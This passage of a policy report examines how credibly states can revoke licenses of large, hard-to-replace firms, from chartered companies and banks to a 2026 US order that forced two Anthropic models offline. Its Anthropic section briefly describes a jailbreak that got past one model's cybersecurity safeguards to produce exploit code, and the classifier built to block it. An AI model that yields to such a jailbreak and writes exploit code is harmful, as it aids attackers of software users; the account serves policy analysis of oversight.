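| Merchant Adventurers, 1614 | No | No | No | No | No | Revoked, then restored in 1617 |
| Virginia Company, 1624 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Revoked for good |
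| East India Company, 1698 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Lost its monopoly, shared it again by 1709 |
| East India Company, 1781 | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Monopoly renewed |
| East India Company, 1813 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Lost its monopoly of the India trade |
| Second Bank of the United States, 1836 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Federal charter lapsed; Pennsylvania granted another |
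| Marginal Freight Railroad, 1872 | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown | Charter repealed; a new company took over the tracks |
| North River Sugar Refining, 1890 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Charter forfeited; the trust regrouped in New Jersey |
| Oakland cable, 1970s | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Operator stayed |

The availability of a replacement operator best fits the outcomes of these cases. In Virginia, in the India trade and on the streets of Boston, someone else was ready to take over, and the old company never got its privilege back. Oakland had fines, deadlines and a fixed term but no easy way to change operators. Clear grounds for revocation seem to have affected whether a government acted fairly more than whether it could revoke. Massachusetts, for example, could revoke the Marginal Freight Railroad's privilege without giving a reason.

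A threat to revoke also fails if the company can easily do without the license. The sugar refiners and the Second Bank lost their charters but stayed in business because other states gave them new ones. The checklist leaves this out because it covers only the harm revocation does to the state.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

That weakness matters more for AI developers than it did for the East India Company. The Crown created the company's monopoly by keeping other English merchants out of Asian trade, so the state could end it simply by letting them in. An AI developer needs no such grant, because anyone with enough chips, data and skilled staff can train a frontier model unless a law forbids it. A legislature would have to prohibit unlicensed training and then stop developers who carried on without a license.

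V should therefore measure what the company would lose from revocation, which may be much less than the business is worth. If a developer worth 100 could move abroad and keep nine-tenths of its value, it would lose only 10. In the example, q would then have to reach 50 percent instead of 5.

Special chips might let a state create a privilege that is easier to withdraw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would need a valid digital license from some authority to perform certain tasks, or to work at all. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. A developer using such chips would be more like a chartered company, because it would need a grant that only the authority could renew.

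Several recent writers compare AI companies with the East India Company, mostly to warn about dependence. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the political scientist Allison Stanger calls the leading laboratories "the AI Raj" and argues that they are taking on public functions, as the East India Company did. Her remedy is a decentralized system founded by civil society. The warning is useful because a company that performs public functions is harder to shut down. But AI laboratories lack the soldiers and tax collectors that the East India Company used to rule Bengal, and their customers can usually refuse to buy.

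*The Invisible Charter*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, questions whether every country can refuse. It argues that countries relying on foreign AI systems they can't inspect or copy gradually let the companies set local norms. Such a country is more like eighteenth-century Bengal than like Parliament, since it never granted the company its powers and can't revoke them at the source. The abstract recommends wider access to computing power, openness about how models behave, and guarantees that users can switch providers. The switching guarantees would directly raise s, and would also help a government that licenses its own developers.

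Marcuzzi and Terzi, who compare the East India Company with SpaceX, argue that international rivalry also discourages a state from acting. A government that disciplines its leading company may fall behind a rival country, so it delays while its dependence on the company grows. In 2025 SpaceX rockets carried 94 percent of the mass that the United States sent into orbit. That year President Trump and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, exchanged threats that neither carried out. Trump threatened to cut the company's government contracts, and Musk threatened in return to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the government off from the International Space Station.

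Most of Marcuzzi and Terzi's proposals would reduce this dependence. Governments could pay to keep a second supplier in business, even at a higher price, and could attach conditions to their purchases while they are still important customers. Marcuzzi and Terzi also suggest that the state buy a small share in the company to gain some oversight. That might help officials learn about problems earlier, but it would conflict with the last item on the checklist, because the state would lose money on its shares whenever it revoked the license.

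Frontier AI is still less concentrated than rocket launches. Several developers sell models that can do much of the same work, so s should be higher than it was for the East India Company in 1773, when nobody else could govern Bengal. But s would fall quickly if the other developers lacked the computing power to serve the users of the one that lost its license, or if they had broken the same rule.

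## How often do modern regulators withdraw the license of a large firm?

Modern regulators withdraw thousands of licenses a year, nearly all from small or inactive firms. A large firm that breaks the rules usually keeps its license but pays a fine, loses one product for a time or has to stop growing. Exceptions include a global bank and one of the world's five biggest auditors.

### Routine cancellations

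Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses financial firms ranging from fund managers to one-person mortgage brokers. About 69,000 were active in late 2025, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA register saw 3,331 new firms in H2* (2026). The FCA canceled 1,456 licenses, which it calls authorizations, in the year to March 2025 and 1,264 in the year to March 2026, according to its *Enforcement data*. The 2026 figure is roughly one firm in 55.

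Most of the cancellations had little to do with serious misconduct. The FCA cancels an authorization if a firm doesn't pay its annual fee, file its returns or confirm its details on the public register. Since September 2022 it has also had a "use it or lose it" power over firms that do none of the business they have permission for. It used this power for 668 of the 851 cancellations that Financial Institutions News (2024) reported for 2023–24. Cancellations tripled between 2021 and 2024, which the FCA counts among its improvements, but much of the increase came from removing dormant firms.

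The FCA doesn't publish the size of the firms it removes, but its other measures suggest how it treats firms that are still doing business. In 2025–26 it fined seven firms an average of about £17 million each, more than any small broker could pay. It also agreed 369 voluntary restrictions and undertakings with firms, and imposed 13 restrictions without consent. One firm with weak controls against financial crime, for example, agreed to take no new clients while it fixed them.

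### Eight large cases

| Case | Offense | Power the state held | Sanction used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI, 1991 | Fraud that hid huge losses | Withdraw its authorization or ask a court to wind it up | Closure | Liquidation |
| HSBC, 2012 | Let drug cartels launder money; evaded sanctions | End its US charter, but only after a conviction | $1.92 billion penalty | Kept its charter |
| TD Bank, 2024 | Left most transactions unmonitored | The same | About $3 billion in penalties; a cap on its US assets | Kept its charter but shrank in the US |
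| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Obstruction of justice | Bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies | Prosecution | Collapsed |
| RKO General, 1980–88 | Misled its regulator | Refuse to renew its broadcasting licenses | Loss of one television station; sale of the others | Left broadcasting |
| Boeing, 2019 | Unsafe flight-control software | Ground an aircraft type; suspend or revoke the certificate to build it | Grounding of the 737 MAX | Back in service after 20 months |
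| Boeing, 2024 | Poor quality control | The same | A cap on monthly production | Cap raised in 2025 |
| Peach Bottom nuclear plant, 1987 | Operators asleep on duty | Suspend or revoke its operating licenses | Shutdown of both reactors | Restarted in 1989 |

### A closed bank and a new law

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had branches in about 70 countries and more than a million depositors. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and much of its management was in London, so for years no single regulator oversaw the whole group. In 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money, paid about $15 million and kept operating. In June 1991 its auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England they had found fraud on an enormous scale. On July 5 regulators in Britain, the United States and several other countries shut its offices simultaneously. A British inquiry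 led by Lord Justice Bingham later criticized the Bank of England for failing to act sooner.

The closure of BCCI shows that regulators can shut down a large international bank, but they acted after it had lost more money than it could repay, when keeping it open would have exposed new depositors to the same loss.

In 1992, the year after the closure, Congress gave US regulators a specific power to end a bank's charter over money laundering. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, if a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters such banks, must give notice that he intends to end the charter and must schedule a hearing. The Comptroller can choose whether to take these steps if the conviction is for failing to guard against laundering or to report large cash transactions, which are crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act.

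A conviction does not end the charter automatically. The Comptroller first has to weigh five things:

- whether directors or senior executives knew of the crime or took part in it
- whether the bank already had policies meant to prevent it
- how fully the bank cooperated with investigators
- what controls it has added since
- how badly closure would affect the local community's access to banking

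The last item gives a bank that is hard to replace a legal argument for keeping its charter.

### HSBC and the hearing regulators feared

No large US bank has lost its charter under this law, though HSBC came close to testing the law. Between 2006 and 2009, its American bank gave Mexico its lowest rating for money-laundering risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from its Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. Other parts of HSBC removed references to Iran and other sanctioned countries from payment messages.

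*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reproduces internal Treasury emails about the HSBC case. By September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended asking HSBC for a guilty plea. On a September 11 call, staff of the Comptroller of the Currency explained that a plea would require him to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's charter, and that they could not rule out a hearing. British regulators on the call replied that even the threat of revoking the charter could cause "a global financial disaster". George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, had sent the chairman of the Federal Reserve a similar warning the day before.

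In November Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to certain terms. The Justice Department had called the terms take-it-or-leave-it, but HSBC negotiated changes, including a softer version of a rule that would have canceled executives' bonuses for poor compliance. HSBC accepted the agreement the following month.

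The staff report comes from Holder's political opponents, the committee never adopted it, and none of the emails records his reasons. But in March 2013 Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said people had misconstrued his remark and that banks were "not too big to jail".

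The threat that alarmed British regulators was also fairly remote. Prosecutors were considering a plea only to Bank Secrecy Act crimes, for which a hearing on revoking HSBC's charter was optional, and the bank could have kept its charter even after a hearing.

### TD Bank and the growth cap

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024, but to charges that did not lead to a hearing. From January 2018 to April 2024 it did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with help from five employees. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, describes a budget rule that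 held every department's costs flat from year to year, including those of the department responsible for catching money launderers.

The bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy under a general statute that the charter law does not mention. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to the Bank Secrecy Act crimes, but a holding company has no bank charter to lose. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) accused the Justice Department of designing the plea to avoid the bank "death penalty". The wording of the law supports her claim that the plea had this effect, but her claim about the motive is an inference. The HSBC emails do show that officials had carefully considered this consequence before.

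The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024) limited TD's size instead of holding a hearing. It capped the total assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion, their level on September 30, 2024. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing its controls, the OCC can make the banks cut their assets by up to 7 percent, about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay. TD also needs permission to open branches or enter new markets, and its directors must justify its spending on compliance before they pay dividends.

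A cap like this has advantages over revocation. Depositors keep their accounts, shareholders lose more the longer the problem lasts, and the regulator can lift the cap once the bank has made the required fixes. By July 2025 TD had cut its US assets by $48 billion, partly to make room for more promising business (American Banker, *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*). TD expected to spend $500 million on compliance in fiscal 2026 (American Banker, *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*).

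The parent company remained profitable after the sanction. *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026 it announced a higher quarterly profit and called the US remediation a continuing priority. Prosecutors also concentrated on lower-ranking staff. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) describes prison sentences for two former mid-level employees who helped funnel nearly half a billion dollars through the bank.

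Regulators can keep a cap on a firm's size in place for a long time because it disrupts so little. After Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at $1.95 trillion in February 2018 and did not lift the cap until June 2025, according to Banking Dive. A regulator could similarly freeze the amount of computing power a frontier developer may use for training, while its existing customers keep the models they have.

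### Did a conviction destroy Arthur Andersen?

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its staff shredded Enron records as investigators closed in. Law professor Samuel Buell, one of the Enron prosecutors, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* that the government offered the firm a deferred prosecution agreement both before and after indicting it. Andersen refused and demanded that prosecutors clear it of wrongdoing. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) recounts that the firm also ran an aggressive public relations campaign.

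In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice. The sentence was mild, at five years' probation and a $500,000 fine (Ainslie, *Indicting corporations revisited*). The real penalty came from securities rules that barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. Andersen agreed to stop by the end of August, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury badly, but the firm had already collapsed.

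Many of Andersen's clients had left before the verdict, which they could do because four other global firms did the same work. Andersen's collapse made those four harder to punish. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a deferred prosecution agreement. A second collapse would have left the largest companies with three auditors to choose from. A country with only a few frontier developers could run out of substitutes just as quickly.

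After Arthur Andersen collapsed, many lawyers assumed that a criminal charge alone could destroy a company. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that, of 51 companies, 36 were still trading as before, 11 had merged or sold themselves on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

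This is good evidence that most companies can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about companies that need a license. Andersen was a partnership, so it isn't in the sample. Prosecutors had also offered deferred agreements to many of the companies they thought a conviction would ruin, so the sample is skewed toward companies more likely to survive. Markoff partly accepts this point and would keep deferred agreements for companies whose core business a conviction really threatens.

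### RKO General's television stations

Broadcasting licenses expire and their owners must apply to renew them, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could punish RKO General without revoking a license. In 1980 it voted 4–3 against renewing RKO's television licenses in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. The reasons included improper payments abroad by RKO's parent company, General Tire, and RKO's dishonesty with the FCC about them. A federal appeals court upheld only the Boston decision, based solely on the dishonesty. A new owner took over the Boston channel in 1982.

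Congress then saved RKO's New York station by passing a law that guaranteed a new license to any station that moved to a state without a commercial VHF channel. RKO moved the station to New Jersey. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold any of its remaining licenses, but the commission let it sell the stations. Disney bought the Los Angeles station for $324 million. RKO kept about two-thirds of the money, and the rest went to a group that had been challenging the station's license since 1965.

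The forced sales removed RKO, a dishonest owner, from the industry and let viewers keep their channels. But they were a weak deterrent, because the company left with hundreds of millions of dollars after more than twenty years of litigation.

### Grounded planes and idle reactors

Regulators moved much faster against Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until March 13, then kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, and Boeing could still build and sell its other models.

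In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The FAA grounded similar planes for about three weeks and barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. A production cap hurts a company only if it could otherwise grow, and Boeing built well below 38 a month for much of 2024.

Revoking Boeing's certificate to build airliners would have been a much bigger step, because only Boeing and Airbus make large passenger jets in quantity, and Airbus had already sold years of its future production.

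Control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania slept, read and played video games on duty, and supervisors tolerated it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded on March 31, 1987 by ordering the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut both reactors. The first did not restart until April 1989. During the shutdown, an industry safety body blamed top management, and the company's chairman and president both left. The commission later fined the company $1.25 million, much less than the cost of replacing two years of electricity.

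Suspension is one step below revocation on Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant it led to a change in the company's leadership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could wait two years because other power plants could supply the region.

### Exceptions, and the problem with famous cases

These regulators usually chose to ground a product, cap growth or force a sale because those measures could stop the harm while preserving the service. When a large firm did lose its right to operate, regulators had less to protect. BCCI was already ruined, and Andersen's clients could switch to one of four other large auditors.

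A government is also more likely to withdraw a large firm's license if doing so would cause little harm in its own country. In February 2019 Estonia ordered Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, to close its Estonian branch within eight months. About €200 billion in payments, many of them suspicious, had passed through the branch. Estonians had other banks to use, and Denmark left the parent bank's license in place.

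London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license in September 2017, when millions of Londoners used the service. Uber could keep operating while it appealed. It changed how it reported crimes to the police, put independent directors on its British board, and won a 15-month license from a court the following year. The authority refused again in 2019 because some drivers had used other people's accounts, and Uber again won in court. The threat of losing its license can therefore lead a popular company to reform even if its service never stops.

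A list of well-known cases can mislead, because unusual events attract attention, while a large company that quietly surrenders a license under pressure may never make the news. Large firms are also few, so revocations among them would be rare even if regulators ignored size. In Britain in 2023–24, 183 of the 851 cancellations had a cause other than disuse. That is about one such cancellation for every 380 firms. If 30 very large firms each faced the same risk every year, there would be a 45 percent chance that none of them would have a license canceled in ten years.

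A better measure would be how often large and small firms lose their licenses after a proven serious offense. HSBC and TD Bank both admitted to crimes and kept their charters, but there is no comparable count for small banks that admitted to crimes.

### Empty threat or effective deterrent?

Revocations of large firms' licenses might be rare because regulators don't dare, or because the threat works so well that they seldom need to. The HSBC emails and TD's record support the first explanation for the biggest banks. US regulators penalized TD in 2013 for weak monitoring, a year after HSBC had kept its charter, yet TD made no important changes to its monitoring for most of the next decade. Any fear of losing the charter did not persuade TD's managers to raise the compliance budget.

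The second explanation has some support too. British financial firms accept most of their restrictions voluntarily, perhaps because they know the FCA could impose worse. HSBC's shares rose on the day of its settlement, according to an Economist article quoted by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, so investors had evidently thought a harsher outcome was possible. Neither fact shows that people feared revocation in particular, since fear of a fine, a prosecution or a growth cap could have the same effect.

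The threat to revoke a charter seems barely credible for the largest banks. Regulators have used suspensions against aircraft makers and nuclear operators, so those firms have more reason to take the threat of suspension seriously.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Random inspections.** If fear of revocation restrains large firms, inspectors who choose their targets at random should find no more serious violations at large firms than at small ones, after allowing for the volume of business. If the threat is empty, they should find more.
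- **Firms that grow.** Researchers could follow the same firm before and after a merger makes it hard to replace. An empty threat predicts that its compliance will get worse.
- **Surprise decisions.** When a regulator unexpectedly spares or closes a large firm, its rivals should change their spending on compliance if they had taken revocation seriously.
- **Internal records.** Board minutes and budget papers might show whether managers ever discussed losing the license. At TD, the papers that prosecutors published mostly concern costs.

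## What happened when the US government cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within five hours. Commerce lifted the order eighteen days later. The United States had no licensing law for AI models at the time. The order was temporary and covered two products, so it was closer to grounding an aircraft than to revoking a company's license.

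| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic shuts off both models worldwide |
| June 18 | Four members of the House question the order |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
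| June 26 | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| By July 8 | The government clears GPT-5.6 for general release |
| Early August | The White House finishes its review framework but does not publish it |

### The executive order of June 2

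In April, Anthropic had announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials then talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says Trump dropped a planned 90-day review period after industry leaders argued it would slow American companies in their race with China.

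The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

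The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that the order did not create a licensing power, although the R Street Institute reads it as a ban on such requirements. Another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power to require export licenses.

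### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

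Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter gave no reason for it.

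The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so blocking other countries' internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order's drawbacks obvious to American customers.

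### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side over the weekend, writing that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found the jailbreak, that it made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly and hoped Fable could return as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust.

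Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, calls the jailbreak narrow. It says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It adds that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

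Anthropic gave more detail on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable had found a flaw and also written code showing how to exploit it. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5.

Both sides agree that officials asked Amodei to withdraw the model and that he didn't. They disagree about whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the request. Anthropic has the better evidence, because the government published neither Amazon's report nor any tests of its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have checked Anthropic's comparison with other models. More than 100 security researchers also objected that the shutdown was hampering legitimate defensive work, according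 to Cyber Security News (2026).

Officials also gave inconsistent reasons for the order. Sacks said it would end once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a further worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

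Some lawyers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February. A federal judge struck down that label in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but the ruling did not concern the June order.

### A license requirement sent by letter

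Under the Export Administration Regulations, companies need a license from the Commerce Department to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license for something it could previously export without one. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

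Commerce has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that provision could justify cutting off a Canadian programmer, and the letter did not say which military-intelligence use Commerce had in mind. The second lets an agency put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

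### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Even if Commerce could control the two models, the order applied only to exports. The weights stayed on servers in the United States while foreign users typed questions and received answers. Commerce therefore needed to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

To cover foreigners in the United States, the letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review argues that ordinary use of a model is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

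Rozenshtein points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered them.

Commerce has two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, access might amount to a release. Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in this argument. The deemed export rule does not cover the finished version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

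Commerce could also argue that some individual answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, are controlled technology. That argument is more plausible, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

Commerce has a much stronger case for controlling the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the actual technology. Controlling only the weights would have spared ordinary users and mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

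Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. No court has properly tested either view.

### Who lost access, and who objected

The order was meant to make the models safer, but it interrupted an allied government's safety test. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access to both models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

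Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, built its product on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export control law, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

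No court seems to have ruled on Legion's suit. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion filed, leaving little for a judge to block. A short suspension can end before any court decides whether it was legal, and the government can then use the same power again.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the order and who would decide. A licensing statute would normally specify both in advance.

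The order also undermined the administration's program to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove the best models from foreign use had made the program's strategy irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

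### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first made sense only because the government could approve each of its users.

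Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, notes that it cleared both models at the same time. In return, Lutnick wrote, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to provide staff and computing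 power for the work.

Anthropic had never objected to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The company complained that the June order lacked a fair, transparent process set out in a statute.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On June 25, thirteen days after the Anthropic letter, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*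 (2026) reports.

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But the company called the limited release the best path to a wider one within weeks.

Fear of a similar letter probably influenced OpenAI, which had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models overnight. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before the Anthropic order. A source also told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like Mythos's, so they might have made the same request even without that order. If so, the order would mainly have made refusing look risky.

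### Is the voluntary framework really a license?

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, Fortune (2026) reports, but the public is not allowed to read it.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from sources who had seen or heard about the text. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The framework excludes open-weight models, although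 those are the hardest to recall once a flaw is found.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. It notes that OpenAI waited for government approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely in July. The right-leaning R Street Institute called the June letter the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed.

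The framework is not formally a license, because a company may still release a model without a review. In practice, the difference is small if the company expects a letter from the Commerce Department the same evening. The best test of this would be a case in which a developer declined a review and released its model anyway. Anthropic's refusal in June is not quite such a case, because it came before the framework existed and concerned a model that was already on sale.

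If the arrangement works like a license, it lacks most of the protections a license holder usually has. Unlike a national bank, a frontier developer has no published standard to meet and no promise of a hearing.

### An easy test of the government's resolve

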